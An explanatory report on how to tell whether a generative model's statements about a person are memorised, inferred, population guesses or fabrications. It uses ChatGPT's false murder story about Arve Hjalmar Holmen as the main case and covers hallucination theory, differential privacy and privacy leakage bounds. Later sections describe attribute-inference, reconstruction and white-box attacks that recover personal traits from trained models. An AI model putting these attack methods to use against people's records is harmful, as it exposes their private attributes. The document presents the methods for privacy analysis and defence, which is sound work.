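# Telling real inference from plausible fabrication in what generative models say about people

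## Four ways a model can produce a statement about a person

People use generative models, which are trained on very large collections of human-made material, to look each other up. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT will often return a fluent biography for any name a user types in. A sentence in that biography may repeat facts from the training material, draw on something the user supplied, describe what is usual for people with that name or job, or have no basis. The wording rarely shows which, so anyone who wants to rely on the sentence, or complain about it, has to find out by other means.

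In August 2024, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply, which became public in March 2025, described a father whose two sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond by the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020. It stated that he had been convicted of murdering them and of trying to murder a third son, and sentenced to 21 years. No one has ever accused Holmen of a crime, and he is not a public figure. But his home town is Trondheim and he does have three sons, according to a complaint that noyb (2025), a digital-rights group in Vienna, filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

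"Hallucination", the usual word for false chatbot output, fits the murders in the answer about Holmen but not the home town, so each claim should be judged separately. A claim here is one checkable statement about one person, taken from a model's output. The answer contains at least seven claims about Holmen: that he is Norwegian, that his family had a home in Trondheim, that he had three sons, that two of them were 7 and 10, that those two died, that a court convicted him, and that the case drew national press coverage. The remark that 21 years is Norway's maximum penalty is not counted because it concerns Norwegian law. Separating the claims also brings out details that press summaries lose. Readers must infer the total of three sons from the mention of two dead boys and a third son. "Home in Trondheim" matches the town Holmen comes from, while noyb blacked out his present place of residence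 in the published complaint.

### How the text comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer w₁ … wₙ to a prompt x is then a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

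Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so later details tend to fit earlier details whether or not either is true. For example, once an answer mentions two murdered sons and an attempt to murder another, a later reference to three sons fits that account.

The formula has no term for truth or for a source. Training adjusts the probabilities to match a large body of text, and where that text repeats a fact many times, a good match usually means getting the fact right. But no pattern leads to a birthday that appears once or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model fitted this way will make errors on such facts even if every training document is correct. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and they all look equally plausible. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should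 get roughly a fifth or more of the birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to, because the usual benchmarks give full credit for a lucky guess and none for that answer.

Information about a person can enter an answer from three places: the model's training data, the conversation, and documents that the software finds by web search and gives to the model. Training data leaves traces in the model's numerical weights, but nobody can simply read them there. The conversation includes the user's prompt, earlier messages, and any notes the chatbot's memory feature has kept from past chats. People often confuse this stored memory with training. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) points out that a chatbot's memory settings control only the saved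 history of interactions, so deleting a saved note doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### The four origins

The origin of a claim is how it came about, and there are four possibilities.

A *memorised* claim reproduces information about a specific training text, beyond the general patterns that would help predict similar unseen text. A film star's date of birth is a typical example, since nobody could work it out from the name. Memorisation can also be approximate, with the model restating a training passage in different words that keep its meaning (Staufer, 2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*).

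A claim *inferred from evidence* follows from material given to the model. Staufer cites work from 2023 in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts, with accuracy of up to 85%. Those predictions depended on which posts the models were given.

A *population guess* is a statement about a person based on what is typical of people with the same name, job or other known traits. When Staufer and Morehouse let 303 residents of the European Union check what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced about them, it was right about sex or gender for 94.4% of those who tried that question. A first name is usually enough to guess this, but it may not fully explain the accuracy, because the tool also gave the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with random pairs. Across all questions, people who thought their name revealed their national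 or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not.

A *fabrication* is a statement with no support in training data about the person, in supplied evidence or in population statistics. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

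### Origin is not truth

Each of the four can yield a true claim or a false one.

| Origin | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | A film star's birth date, as many biographies print it | An employer the person has since left |
| Inferred from evidence | "Farmer", for a man who writes about milking his cows at five | "Farmer", for a man minding his brother's cows for a week |
| Population guess | Norwegian as first language, for a man with a Norwegian name raised in Oslo | The same guess, for a man with a Norwegian name raised in Texas |
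| Fabrication | A date picked at random that happens to be the right birthday | Holmen's murder conviction |

Models do sometimes name an outdated employer. xAI's Grok-3 gave Paramount as the employer of the actor and director Ida Lupino, but the reference answer was Warner Bros. Staufer and Morehouse attribute the mismatch to an earlier stage of her career. The scoring counted the claim as wrong, although it very probably came from accurate text about her. Conversely, a guessed birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, and a correct guess is no evidence that the model holds any information about the person.

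A model can also draw false inferences from accurate documents. Microsoft's Copilot portrayed the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on, a case mentioned in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. His name appeared alongside those crimes in print, but the articles were accurate, so there was no error in them to fix.

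Writers disagree about what "hallucination" covers, and these mixed cases count as hallucinations under some definitions but not others. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Lupino's old employer is a hallucination only by the first definition, and the lucky birthday only by the second. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis for privacy professionals, requires a hallucination to be both new and false, which excludes both cases. "Fabrication" is clearer because it refers to missing support, whether or not the statement is true.

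### The counterfactual test

We can largely tell these four ways apart by asking whether the output would have changed if the fact about this person had been different. If it would have, the output carries information about the person. Otherwise, a correct claim is correct because the person is typical, or by luck.

The test is easy to apply to Holmen's conviction. The fact was different, since he had committed no crime, and the model still produced the claim. That alone does not prove fabrication, because a false claim can rest on an outdated record, a namesake or a misread article. noyb therefore searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with any murder, The Decoder reports. The pond and the prison term could have come from coverage of somebody else's crime, which a search by name would miss. Even then, the conviction would be a fabrication about Holmen, and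 that is the best reading of the public evidence.

By contrast, a population guess is enough to explain the claim that he is Norwegian, even though it is true. The model would very likely have produced "Norwegian" for a Dane with the same name too.

That leaves the home town, the three sons and the boys' ages. Would the answer have been different if Holmen had come from Bergen and had two daughters? Researchers can't change his life to find out, so they change the prompt. Staufer and Morehouse replace the name with "this person", and also ask the same questions about 100 invented names. If a value comes up just as strongly without the real name, it isn't evidence that the model has information about that person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) uses altered profiles of public figures. If a model's output matches the real biography and contradicts the profile in the prompt, it must be drawing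 on training. A fair test of the Holmen answer would give the 2024 version of ChatGPT a few hundred invented Norwegian names and count how often it gives Trondheim as the home town.

### What the record leaves open

noyb published a screenshot of the answer and not the whole conversation. Holmen had run several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb told the BBC that these produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It also conceded that they could have influenced the answer about his children. If Holmen had typed the word Trondheim or mentioned his sons earlier in the chat, those claims came from the prompt and show nothing about the training data. The memory feature was off, by noyb's account. noyb says as well that other users' accounts could reproduce the answer, but it has not shared evidence of that.

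The Decoder asked ChatGPT and four rival chatbots the question, and none of them produced the murder story. This is weak evidence about the 2024 model, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT by then. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and the story about Holmen no longer appears.

Holmen takes the boys' ages as a sign that ChatGPT had some accurate information about him. The gap between 7 and 10 roughly matches a real gap between his sons, and noyb calls the likeness eerie, though it blacked out the true figure. However, three years is an ordinary gap between brothers, and a family with three sons has three age gaps that a guess could match. The number of sons could follow from the number of victims in the story. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and an obvious setting for a Norwegian story. None of this rules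 out memorisation, but for a man with no public profile, earlier messages and ordinary guesswork look at least as likely. *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (Lomas, 2025) reported that noyb could not determine why the chatbot produced this particular history.

OpenAI may hold records that would settle the matter, and a regulator could ask for them. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed its complaint under the accuracy rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. It also argued that Norway could handle the case itself because OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions about ChatGPT. The case still went to Ireland. noyb's log lists the Irish Data Protection Commission as lead authority from 30 June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in late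 November 2026. A quick answer from a regulator seems unlikely. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one final European decision over the launch of ChatGPT, an Italian fine of €15 million, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

Someone with an output like Holmen's and no access to OpenAI's records can still get a good way by working in this order:

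1. Split the output into single claims.
2. Establish what the model could have had about the person, from training, the conversation or a search.
3. Compare each claim with a guess from population statistics.
4. Test whether the detail was memorised, using names or texts the model cannot have seen.
5. If the output is a face or a sharpened image, check whether it shows the real person.
6. Look for the evidence behind anything that seems inferred.
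7. Weigh the model's own confidence.
8. Assess the harm, with true and false claims kept apart.

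## How much a model could know about the person

The second step on that list, establishing what the model could have had about the person, is partly about how much information it had. Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and the number of bits available limits how often anyone can name the right answer. A date of birth is a good fact to practise on.

### Bits of uncertainty

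Suppose that all anyone knows about a woman is that she is alive and under 96. Her date of birth is then one of about 35,000 days. If every day is equally likely, finding the right one takes about 15 yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list, because log₂ 35,000 ≈ 15. This number is the *entropy* of the date, in bits. The general formula also covers values that are not equally likely:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

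Uneven probabilities lower the result, so real dates of birth come out a little under 15 bits (more people are 40 than 90).

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that an observation Y removes on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Learning the woman's year of birth removes about 6.6 bits and leaves 8.5 bits for the day within the year. A CV that gives the year she left school might narrow her birth year to three possibilities, or about 1,100 days, which leaves about 10 bits.

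A model's answer about her stands at the end of a chain. Facts about her shape some documents, the documents shape the model's weights during training, and the weights shape the answer. According to the *data-processing inequality*, no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point:

I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; model) ≤ I(fact; training data)

Anything the user supplies enters the chain at the last step and counts separately. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) applies the inequality to training itself, so anything an attacker derives from a trained model contains no more bits of information about a record than the training process passed to the model.

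So if a model's training data held nothing about the woman, the best it can do is name the date that is most probable given the supplied evidence and population statistics. Its chance of being right is the probability of that date, which is about 1 in 1,100 with the CV. A larger or more capable model may use the evidence better, but its chance of being right can't exceed that figure.

"Nothing about the woman" is a hard condition to meet, though. A birthday post by her twin brother counts as data about her, even if it never names her. A model can also be right by luck. If a million people who are entirely absent from the data ask for their own date of birth, and the model guesses each time, about 29 of them will get the right one.

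### A limit on correct answers

Most real cases lie somewhere between no information and all of it, and *Fano's inequality* covers these. Imagine someone who reads the model's output and makes the best guess it permits. To give this person the true date for certain, a helper must tell them whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, the helper must also tell them which of the other dates is correct, which takes up to log₂(K − 1) bits when there are K possible values. The uncertainty that remains after reading the output cannot exceed the average length of that help. For K equally likely values, this rearranges to:

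success rate ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ K

If the output carries 3 bits of information about a 15-bit date, the chance of guessing the date correctly is at most (3 + 1)/15, or 27%. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, solve the full inequality numerically instead of using this shortcut. Doing so here would lower the limit to about 25%. Both limits are far above the 0.003% chance that a blind guess is right.

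The limit gets tighter as the number of possible values grows:

| Fact | Possible values | Entropy | Blind guess | Limit with 3 bits of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of birth | 12 | 3.6 bits | 8% | none |
| Birthday without the year | 365 | 8.5 bits | 0.3% | 47% |
| Full date of birth | 35,000 | 15 bits | 0.003% | 27% |
| Ten-digit account number | 10 billion | 33 bits | 1 in 10 billion | 12% |

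For short lists the shortcut rules nothing out, because the result exceeds 100%. That includes every yes-or-no claim, such as whether a court convicted Holmen. The shortcut is also too loose for long lists. With no information, it allows a success rate of nearly 7% on a full date of birth, when the true figure is 1 in 35,000.

### What an average hides

An average of three bits out of 15 could mean that the model has a faint hint about everybody, or that it holds the exact dates of a fifth of the people and nothing on the rest, since 0.2 × 15 = 3. In the second case the success rate is 20%, which is well within the limit. An average bound therefore doesn't rule out that the model knows a particular person's exact date.

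That calculation assumes that the model answers "unknown" for the other four-fifths. If it gives random dates for them instead, its answers carry only about 2.3 bits on average, 0.7 fewer, because the reader can't be sure which dates to believe. The exposed people are no better off, because their correct dates are still in the output among the invented ones.

A worst-case bound limits every output for every person. Under a worst-case bound of three bits, no output can make any date more than eight times (2³) as probable as it was before. The chance of naming the right date is then at most 8 in 35,000, or about 0.02%, compared with 27% if the three bits are an average.

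Worst-case figures tend to overstate how much a model leaks about most people. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, estimate leakage separately for each training record. Their estimates match how vulnerable the records are to attack, and they support the view that training methods with weak worst-case guarantees still leak little about the vast majority of records. This kind of estimate would be the most useful one for someone worried about their own record, but only the developer can compute it, and the developer would have to keep it secret because it depends on the private data.

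### Differential privacy

The best-known worst-case guarantee is *differential privacy*. It is a property of a training procedure M, not of a particular answer. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O)

A small ε means that one record has little effect on which model training produces. The usual method limits how far each training example can move the weights at each step and then adds random noise. Its guarantee is slightly weaker and may fail with a small probability δ.

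By Bayes' rule, the definition also limits how much seeing the model can change an observer's odds. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman's record contains a certain diagnosis, which is odds of 1 to 9. If ε = 1, seeing the model can multiply or divide those odds by at most e, about 2.72. The observer's estimate can therefore rise to about 23% at most (odds of 2.72 to 9) or fall to about 4% at the lowest. The limit holds even if the observer already has every other record in the training data.

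Differential privacy doesn't restrict population guesses. Its definition compares a model trained on the person's record with one trained on a different record in its place, and a population guess comes out the same both times. A model can learn from thousands of other people that men with a certain name nearly always speak Norwegian, and it will output this about a man whose record it was never trained on. This may change the observer's odds a lot, but the change comes from other people's data.

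The unit of protection also matters. If a "record" is one document and five articles mention the diagnosis, the factor is e⁵, about 148, and the observer's 10% could rise to 94%.

Choosing ε means trading privacy against accuracy. Bourne and Allison repeat a common scale in which an ε up to 1 gives strong protection, up to 10 reasonable protection, and above 10 weak protection. Guo, Karrer and colleagues cite tests on handwritten digits, an easy task, where practically every private method needed an ε of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy. At an ε of 2, the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to be right 88% of the time about whether a given record was in the training data.

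### What counts as reconstruction

Protection against that kind of attack is more than many people need. Someone may not mind others knowing that a phone company has their record, as long as nobody can work out what is in it. Researchers have therefore tried to define *reconstruction*, the recovery of a record's contents. This is hard mainly because recovery is difficult to distinguish from a good guess.

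Guo and colleagues set it up as a game. A developer trains a model on public records plus one private record with an unknown attribute. The attacker sees the model and all the public records, and names a value. The score, called *advantage*, is

(success rate − p\*) / (1 − p\*)

where p\* is the success rate of the best guess made without the model. If nine in ten nurses in a population are women, an attacker who answers "female" for every nurse is right 90% of the time and has an advantage of zero.

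Fano's inequality then limits any attacker's advantage, and the limit depends on how many values the attribute can take. A privacy setting too weak to hide whether someone is in the data can still protect a ten-digit number. Guo and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on one sentence that gave John Smith's credit card number as a single random token out of 50,256. At a leakage setting where the limit was nearly 0.5, their simulated attack's advantage stayed well below it.

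Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, also measure attacks against a baseline. Their baseline, κ, is the success rate of the best attack that ignores the model. If training was ε-differentially private, no attack can succeed more often than κ × e^ε. For a date of birth that could be guessed without the model 1 time in 35,000, ε = 1 limits the success rate to 2.72 in 35,000. The bound is convenient because κ is the only number the analyst has to estimate about what the attacker knew beforehand.

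A single baseline can hide a real breach. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset are copies of the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of ordinary citizens. An attacker who ignores the model and submits the Mona Lisa will almost always have recovered a picture from the dataset. The baseline is close to 100%, and no attack can beat it by a meaningful margin, so recovering a private citizen's photograph from the model would not count as a success.

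Their remedy is to compare the attacker with itself. The attacker studies the model and submits a picture z. The analyst checks z against the real training set S, and also against a fresh set T drawn from the same source, which the model never saw. Training is safe, in their terms, if for every attacker

P(z matches S) ≤ e^ε × P(z matches T) + δ

The Mona Lisa matches both sets, so the match is not evidence of a breach. The citizen's photograph matches only S, which is a breach. Cohen and colleagues call the property *Narcissus resiliency*, after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his reflection. The fresh dataset serves the same purpose as the invented Norwegian names proposed for testing the Holmen answer.

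This definition applies to a training procedure. Someone with only a finished chatbot can't retrain it on new data, so Cohen and colleagues treat *extraction* from a fixed model separately. Earlier work counted a text as extractable if some program could produce it from the model, but every text passes that test, because the program could simply contain the text. Requiring the program to be shorter than the text doesn't fix this, since a few words of code can print "34" a thousand times without using a model. The attack's length should instead be compared with the text's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the text without the model. If a short prompt produces a long passage that has no short description, the passage must have come from the model.

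Facts about people are awkward for this test because they are short. A date of birth takes 15 bits, less than the memory used by two typed characters, so nearly any prompt is long enough to reveal it.

All these definitions either treat recovery as a hit or a miss or need someone to set a threshold for a near miss. That suits a card number better than a picture, because even a blurred likeness may do harm. In an October 2026 paper, Bourne and Allison instead calculate a lower bound on the attacker's average error. They combine the number of bits that training can leak, which a developer can calculate before training starts, with the entropy of the data source, estimated from a sample. The bound is a fraction of the error of the best guess made without the model. For a classifier trained on celebrity photographs with ε = 16, which counts as weak protection, no attacker can get the average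 pixel error below 51% of that guess's error. On a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, the bound was 59%. The classifier lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

The developer can also choose which features of a picture the error should measure. However, the floor applies to the average error. Bourne and Allison found errors below the floor for some individual pictures in their experiments, and they warn that the guarantee does not rule this out for particular records or groups.

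### Storage capacity

A model's size can't settle whether it holds anything about an obscure person. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models can store. The researchers trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them, and the information they contain is known exactly. The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits it took to describe the strings using the trained model. As they added data, this saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

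The measured capacity per parameter varies with the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts that each appear 1,000 times in training, and estimates that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A similar random-data test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

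At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. The dates of birth of everyone alive would take around 120 billion bits, so the model can't have memorised them all. But one date of birth takes only about four parameters' worth of capacity, so the model could still have memorised a particular person's.

The same goes for the amount of training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which has room for about 0.002 bits per token. They conclude that for most modern models a standard test can't tell whether the average text was in the training data. But they had carefully removed duplicates, so this conclusion doesn't cover a biography copied across fifty websites. Even tiny models can hold a lot about a single item. Balle and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training pictures from an image classifier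 with 55,000 parameters, though their attacker knew all the other training pictures.

### Why models answer anyway

A model with no data about the woman could say it doesn't know, but it often gives a birth date instead. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the rule that such errors are at least about as common as birthdays seen exactly once in training. It builds on a method associated with Alan Turing, which estimates how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear exactly once.

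If a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, then roughly 200 of the next 1,000 mentions in similar text will be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A model that imitates the text closely will state birthdays for such people about as often. Nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong, so about 20% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

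Facts seen once are only used to estimate how many errors a model will make. The errors themselves concern people whose birthdays were missing from the data, and a model may well have stored a birthday it saw only once. A single mention in the data is therefore no sign that a model's claim about someone is false.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and can decline to answer, and a version appeared in the journal Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). With a probability of at least 99%, the 2025 paper proves,

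error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question, and m is the number of wrong answers available, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures *miscalibration*, the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in real text. It is unrelated to the δ in differential privacy. With a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so if s is 20%, the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 percentage points, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors at that s.

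This result depends on several assumptions. Each right answer must be random and independent of the others, so there is no pattern to learn. Birthdays nearly meet this condition, but first languages don't, because a person's name gives clues to their language. The training data must contain no errors, and users must ask about people in the same proportions as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where those two conditions fail. Finally, δ must be small. They argue that the first stage of training makes it small, because a model with a large δ could still improve its predictions by simply rescaling its probabilities.

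Experiments support the direction of the argument more than its numbers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit precise coefficients to the relationship, but they varied a good deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The 20% in the example is therefore not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

Poor calibration doesn't make a model truthful either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions and show that any model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. This is because it cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. More training data alone does not prevent the errors.

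A model can avoid errors by abstaining. It could answer "I don't know" to every question, or look up answers in a fixed list of facts and decline everything else. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They blame its persistence partly on scoring that marks answers simply as right or wrong, which nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is much worse than abstaining.

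*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, shows how abstaining can reduce hallucination. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave descriptions that matched the reference for 38.8% of the subjects. Llama declined to answer for about 31% of them and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma declined for under 3% and hallucinated on almost 59%. The drawback is that a model can leave many questions unanswered, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of them.

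## Comparing the output with a guess from population statistics

A model can be right about a person without having any information about them. In Staufer and Morehouse's test with EU residents, eight people checked GPT-4o's answer to how many people they had killed. Seven of the answers were correct. The true number is zero for almost everybody, so a tool that always printed "0" would probably have got all eight right.

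A correct claim therefore means little until we know how often a guess would have been correct. To find out, choose a reference population, meaning the people who share every trait the model could have seen. Look up the base rate, the share of them for whom the claim is true. Then compare the output with the best guess those figures allow, which is the value *t* that maximises

P(t | everything else the model could have seen)

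Most mistakes happen in choosing the population. Suppose a prompt includes Jane Doe's first name and the chatbot states that she is a woman. If 99% of people called Jane are women (the figure Staufer and Morehouse use as an illustration), the claim adds almost nothing. Comparing it with all adults, about half of whom are women, would make it look mildly informative. If the prompt had also mentioned her job, the right population would be people called Jane in that job. Censuses, surveys and name registers supply many of these figures. For groups too narrow for any published table, one can ask the model about invented people with the same traits and count how often it gives each answer.

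### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is *accuracy gain*:

accuracy gain = share of outputs that are right − share of best guesses that are right

If a model gets the sex of 93% of nurses right, and always answering "female" gets 90% right, the model's gain is 3 percentage points. The advantage score from the previous section divides this gain by the largest possible gain, here 10 points, which gives 30%.

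A model can leak personal records even when its accuracy gain is near zero. Suppose one nurse in ten is a man, and a model tested on 10,000 nurses holds the records of ten of the men. It answers "male" for those ten and "female" for the other 9,990. Its accuracy is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than if it had always guessed "female", yet it exposes ten men. *Precision among the most confident cases* can detect this leak by measuring how many of the ten nurses for whom the model most strongly favours "male" are men. Ten out of ten would be alarming, since population statistics predict about one.

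Both measures need outputs about many people. Someone with one output about one person can use the *likelihood ratio* of a correct answer:

likelihood ratio = P(correct | the model had the fact) / P(correct | the model guessed)

By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the model had the fact are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For full dates of birth, GPT-4o's precision on 100 famous people was 83%, which can serve as a rough numerator. A blind guess is right about 1 time in 35,000, or about 0.003% of the time. (Staufer and Morehouse print "< 0.00003%", apparently because they did not multiply the fraction by 100.) The ratio is then 0.83 × 35,000, or about 29,000, which raises a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model had the date to about 97%. For "Jane Doe is a woman", the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.99, or 1.01, so the odds barely change.

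The denominator of the ratio is how often the model would name this value when guessing, which can differ from the value's share of the population. About 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim. If ChatGPT gave Trondheim as the home town for 20% of invented Norwegian names, the correct home town in the Holmen answer would have a ratio of at most 5, instead of the 25 that the population share suggests. A correct claim about an unusual trait is usually stronger evidence than one about a common trait, because the model is usually less likely to guess the unusual trait.

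Multiplying the ratios for several claims is valid only if the guesses are independent. "Norwegian citizen", "speaks Norwegian" and "lives in Norway" are close to a single guess. Wrong claims also have to count. A biography made of twenty guesses, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being right, will contain one correct guess on average, and a reader who remembers only that guess will overrate the biography.

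### Attribute inference and imputation

Privacy researchers ran into this problem well before chatbots. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and other details. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), an adversary used the predicted dose and known background facts to infer the patient's genetic markers. This is called attribute inference, which means using a trained model to work out an unknown attribute of a person whose other attributes are known.

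Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, set out how it works. The attacker knows everything about the patient except the genetic variant, and also knows the true outcome *y*, which here is the dose. The attacker puts each possible variant *t* into the model and notes the prediction y′ₜ. The guess is the variant with the highest value of

P(t) × P(model predicts y′ₜ | true outcome is y)

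Suppose 60% of people have variant A and 40% have variant B. The attacker runs the model on the patient's data twice, once with each variant filled in, and gets a predicted dose each time. Among patients who actually take the same dose as this patient, the model predicts the first dose for only 20% and the second for 70%. Multiplying each percentage by the variant's frequency gives 0.12 for A and 0.28 for B, so the attacker names B.

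The procedure doesn't require the patient to have been in the training data, because it relies on a general relation between genes and doses that also holds for people outside the data. The formula treats the patient's traits as independent, which Jayaraman and Evans call a very strong assumption. If the attacker knows the patient's ancestry, P(t) should be the share of people of that ancestry who have t.

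Statisticians use a similar procedure called *imputation*, which fills in a missing attribute from population statistics without a model trained on the person's record. Survey researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and nobody traditionally regarded it as a privacy problem. Jayaraman and Evans asked how much of the attacks' success imputation could explain.

They used 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals and 1,676,013 records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 survey data. They drew 50,000 records from each dataset and trained a small neural network, the target model, to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had or whether a person earned more than $90,000. They then hid one attribute and tried to recover it. For the imputation guess, they trained a separate network to predict the hidden attribute from the rest of the record, without access to the target model.

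The attacks used only the target model's outputs. One, by Yeom and colleagues, tests which completed record looks like training data. Another, by Mehnaz and colleagues, compares the model's predictions and confidence for each possible value. Jayaraman and Evans added two based on the model's confidence in the correct outcome.

| Method | Sex (Census) | Race (Census) | Sex (Texas) | Ethnicity (Texas) |
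|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' attack | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Model's confidence × imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

On three of the four attributes, always guessing the most common value was at least as accurate as every attack except the combined one, which includes imputation. Two attacks got race right only 6% of the time because they did not account for how common each of the seven values is. The combined attack was the most accurate on all four attributes, but it beat plain imputation by just one to five percentage points.

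Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the earlier attacks reveal nothing that imputation would not. The table supports this for every attribute except sex in the Census data, where the claim is slightly too strong because Mehnaz and colleagues' attack reached 63%, compared with 59% for imputation. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tables, extends the point to released data, where every better imputation method is also a better attack.

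### What access to the weights adds

Average accuracy gives most weight to common values, but the people with the most to lose often have rare values. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also measured the precision of each method's most confident predictions. They used each method to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 Texas patients in the training data. About 28% of the 10,000 were Hispanic, so picking at random would give a precision of about 28%.

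They also built a *white-box* attack, which reads the model's internals. The attacker starts with some records whose ethnicity is known, changes the label on every non-Hispanic record to "Hispanic", and runs them all through the model. Some of the network's units respond more strongly to the real Hispanic records than to the altered ones. The attack picks the ten units that best separate the two groups and scores new patients by those units' average response.

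The results depended heavily on how many complete records the attacker already had from the same population:

| Precision in the top 100 | 5,000 known records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Model's outputs combined with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| White-box combined with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 50 known records, imputation did worse than picking at random, while the white-box attacks still got about half right. With 5,000, access to the model no longer helped much. According to the paper's summary, imputation then outperforms the best white-box attack, but the reported figures are 62% for imputation and 64% for that attack. The claim does hold for the white-box attack used alone, which got 49%. The two-point difference is within the margin of error, so it is best read as a tie.

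Even when the attacker had 5,000 records, the white-box attack found Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. In an average run, about 76 patients got a score above 0.9 from the white-box attack but less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic from imputation. About 39 of them (51%) were Hispanic, compared with 28% of all patients. The attacker's own records can't explain this difference.

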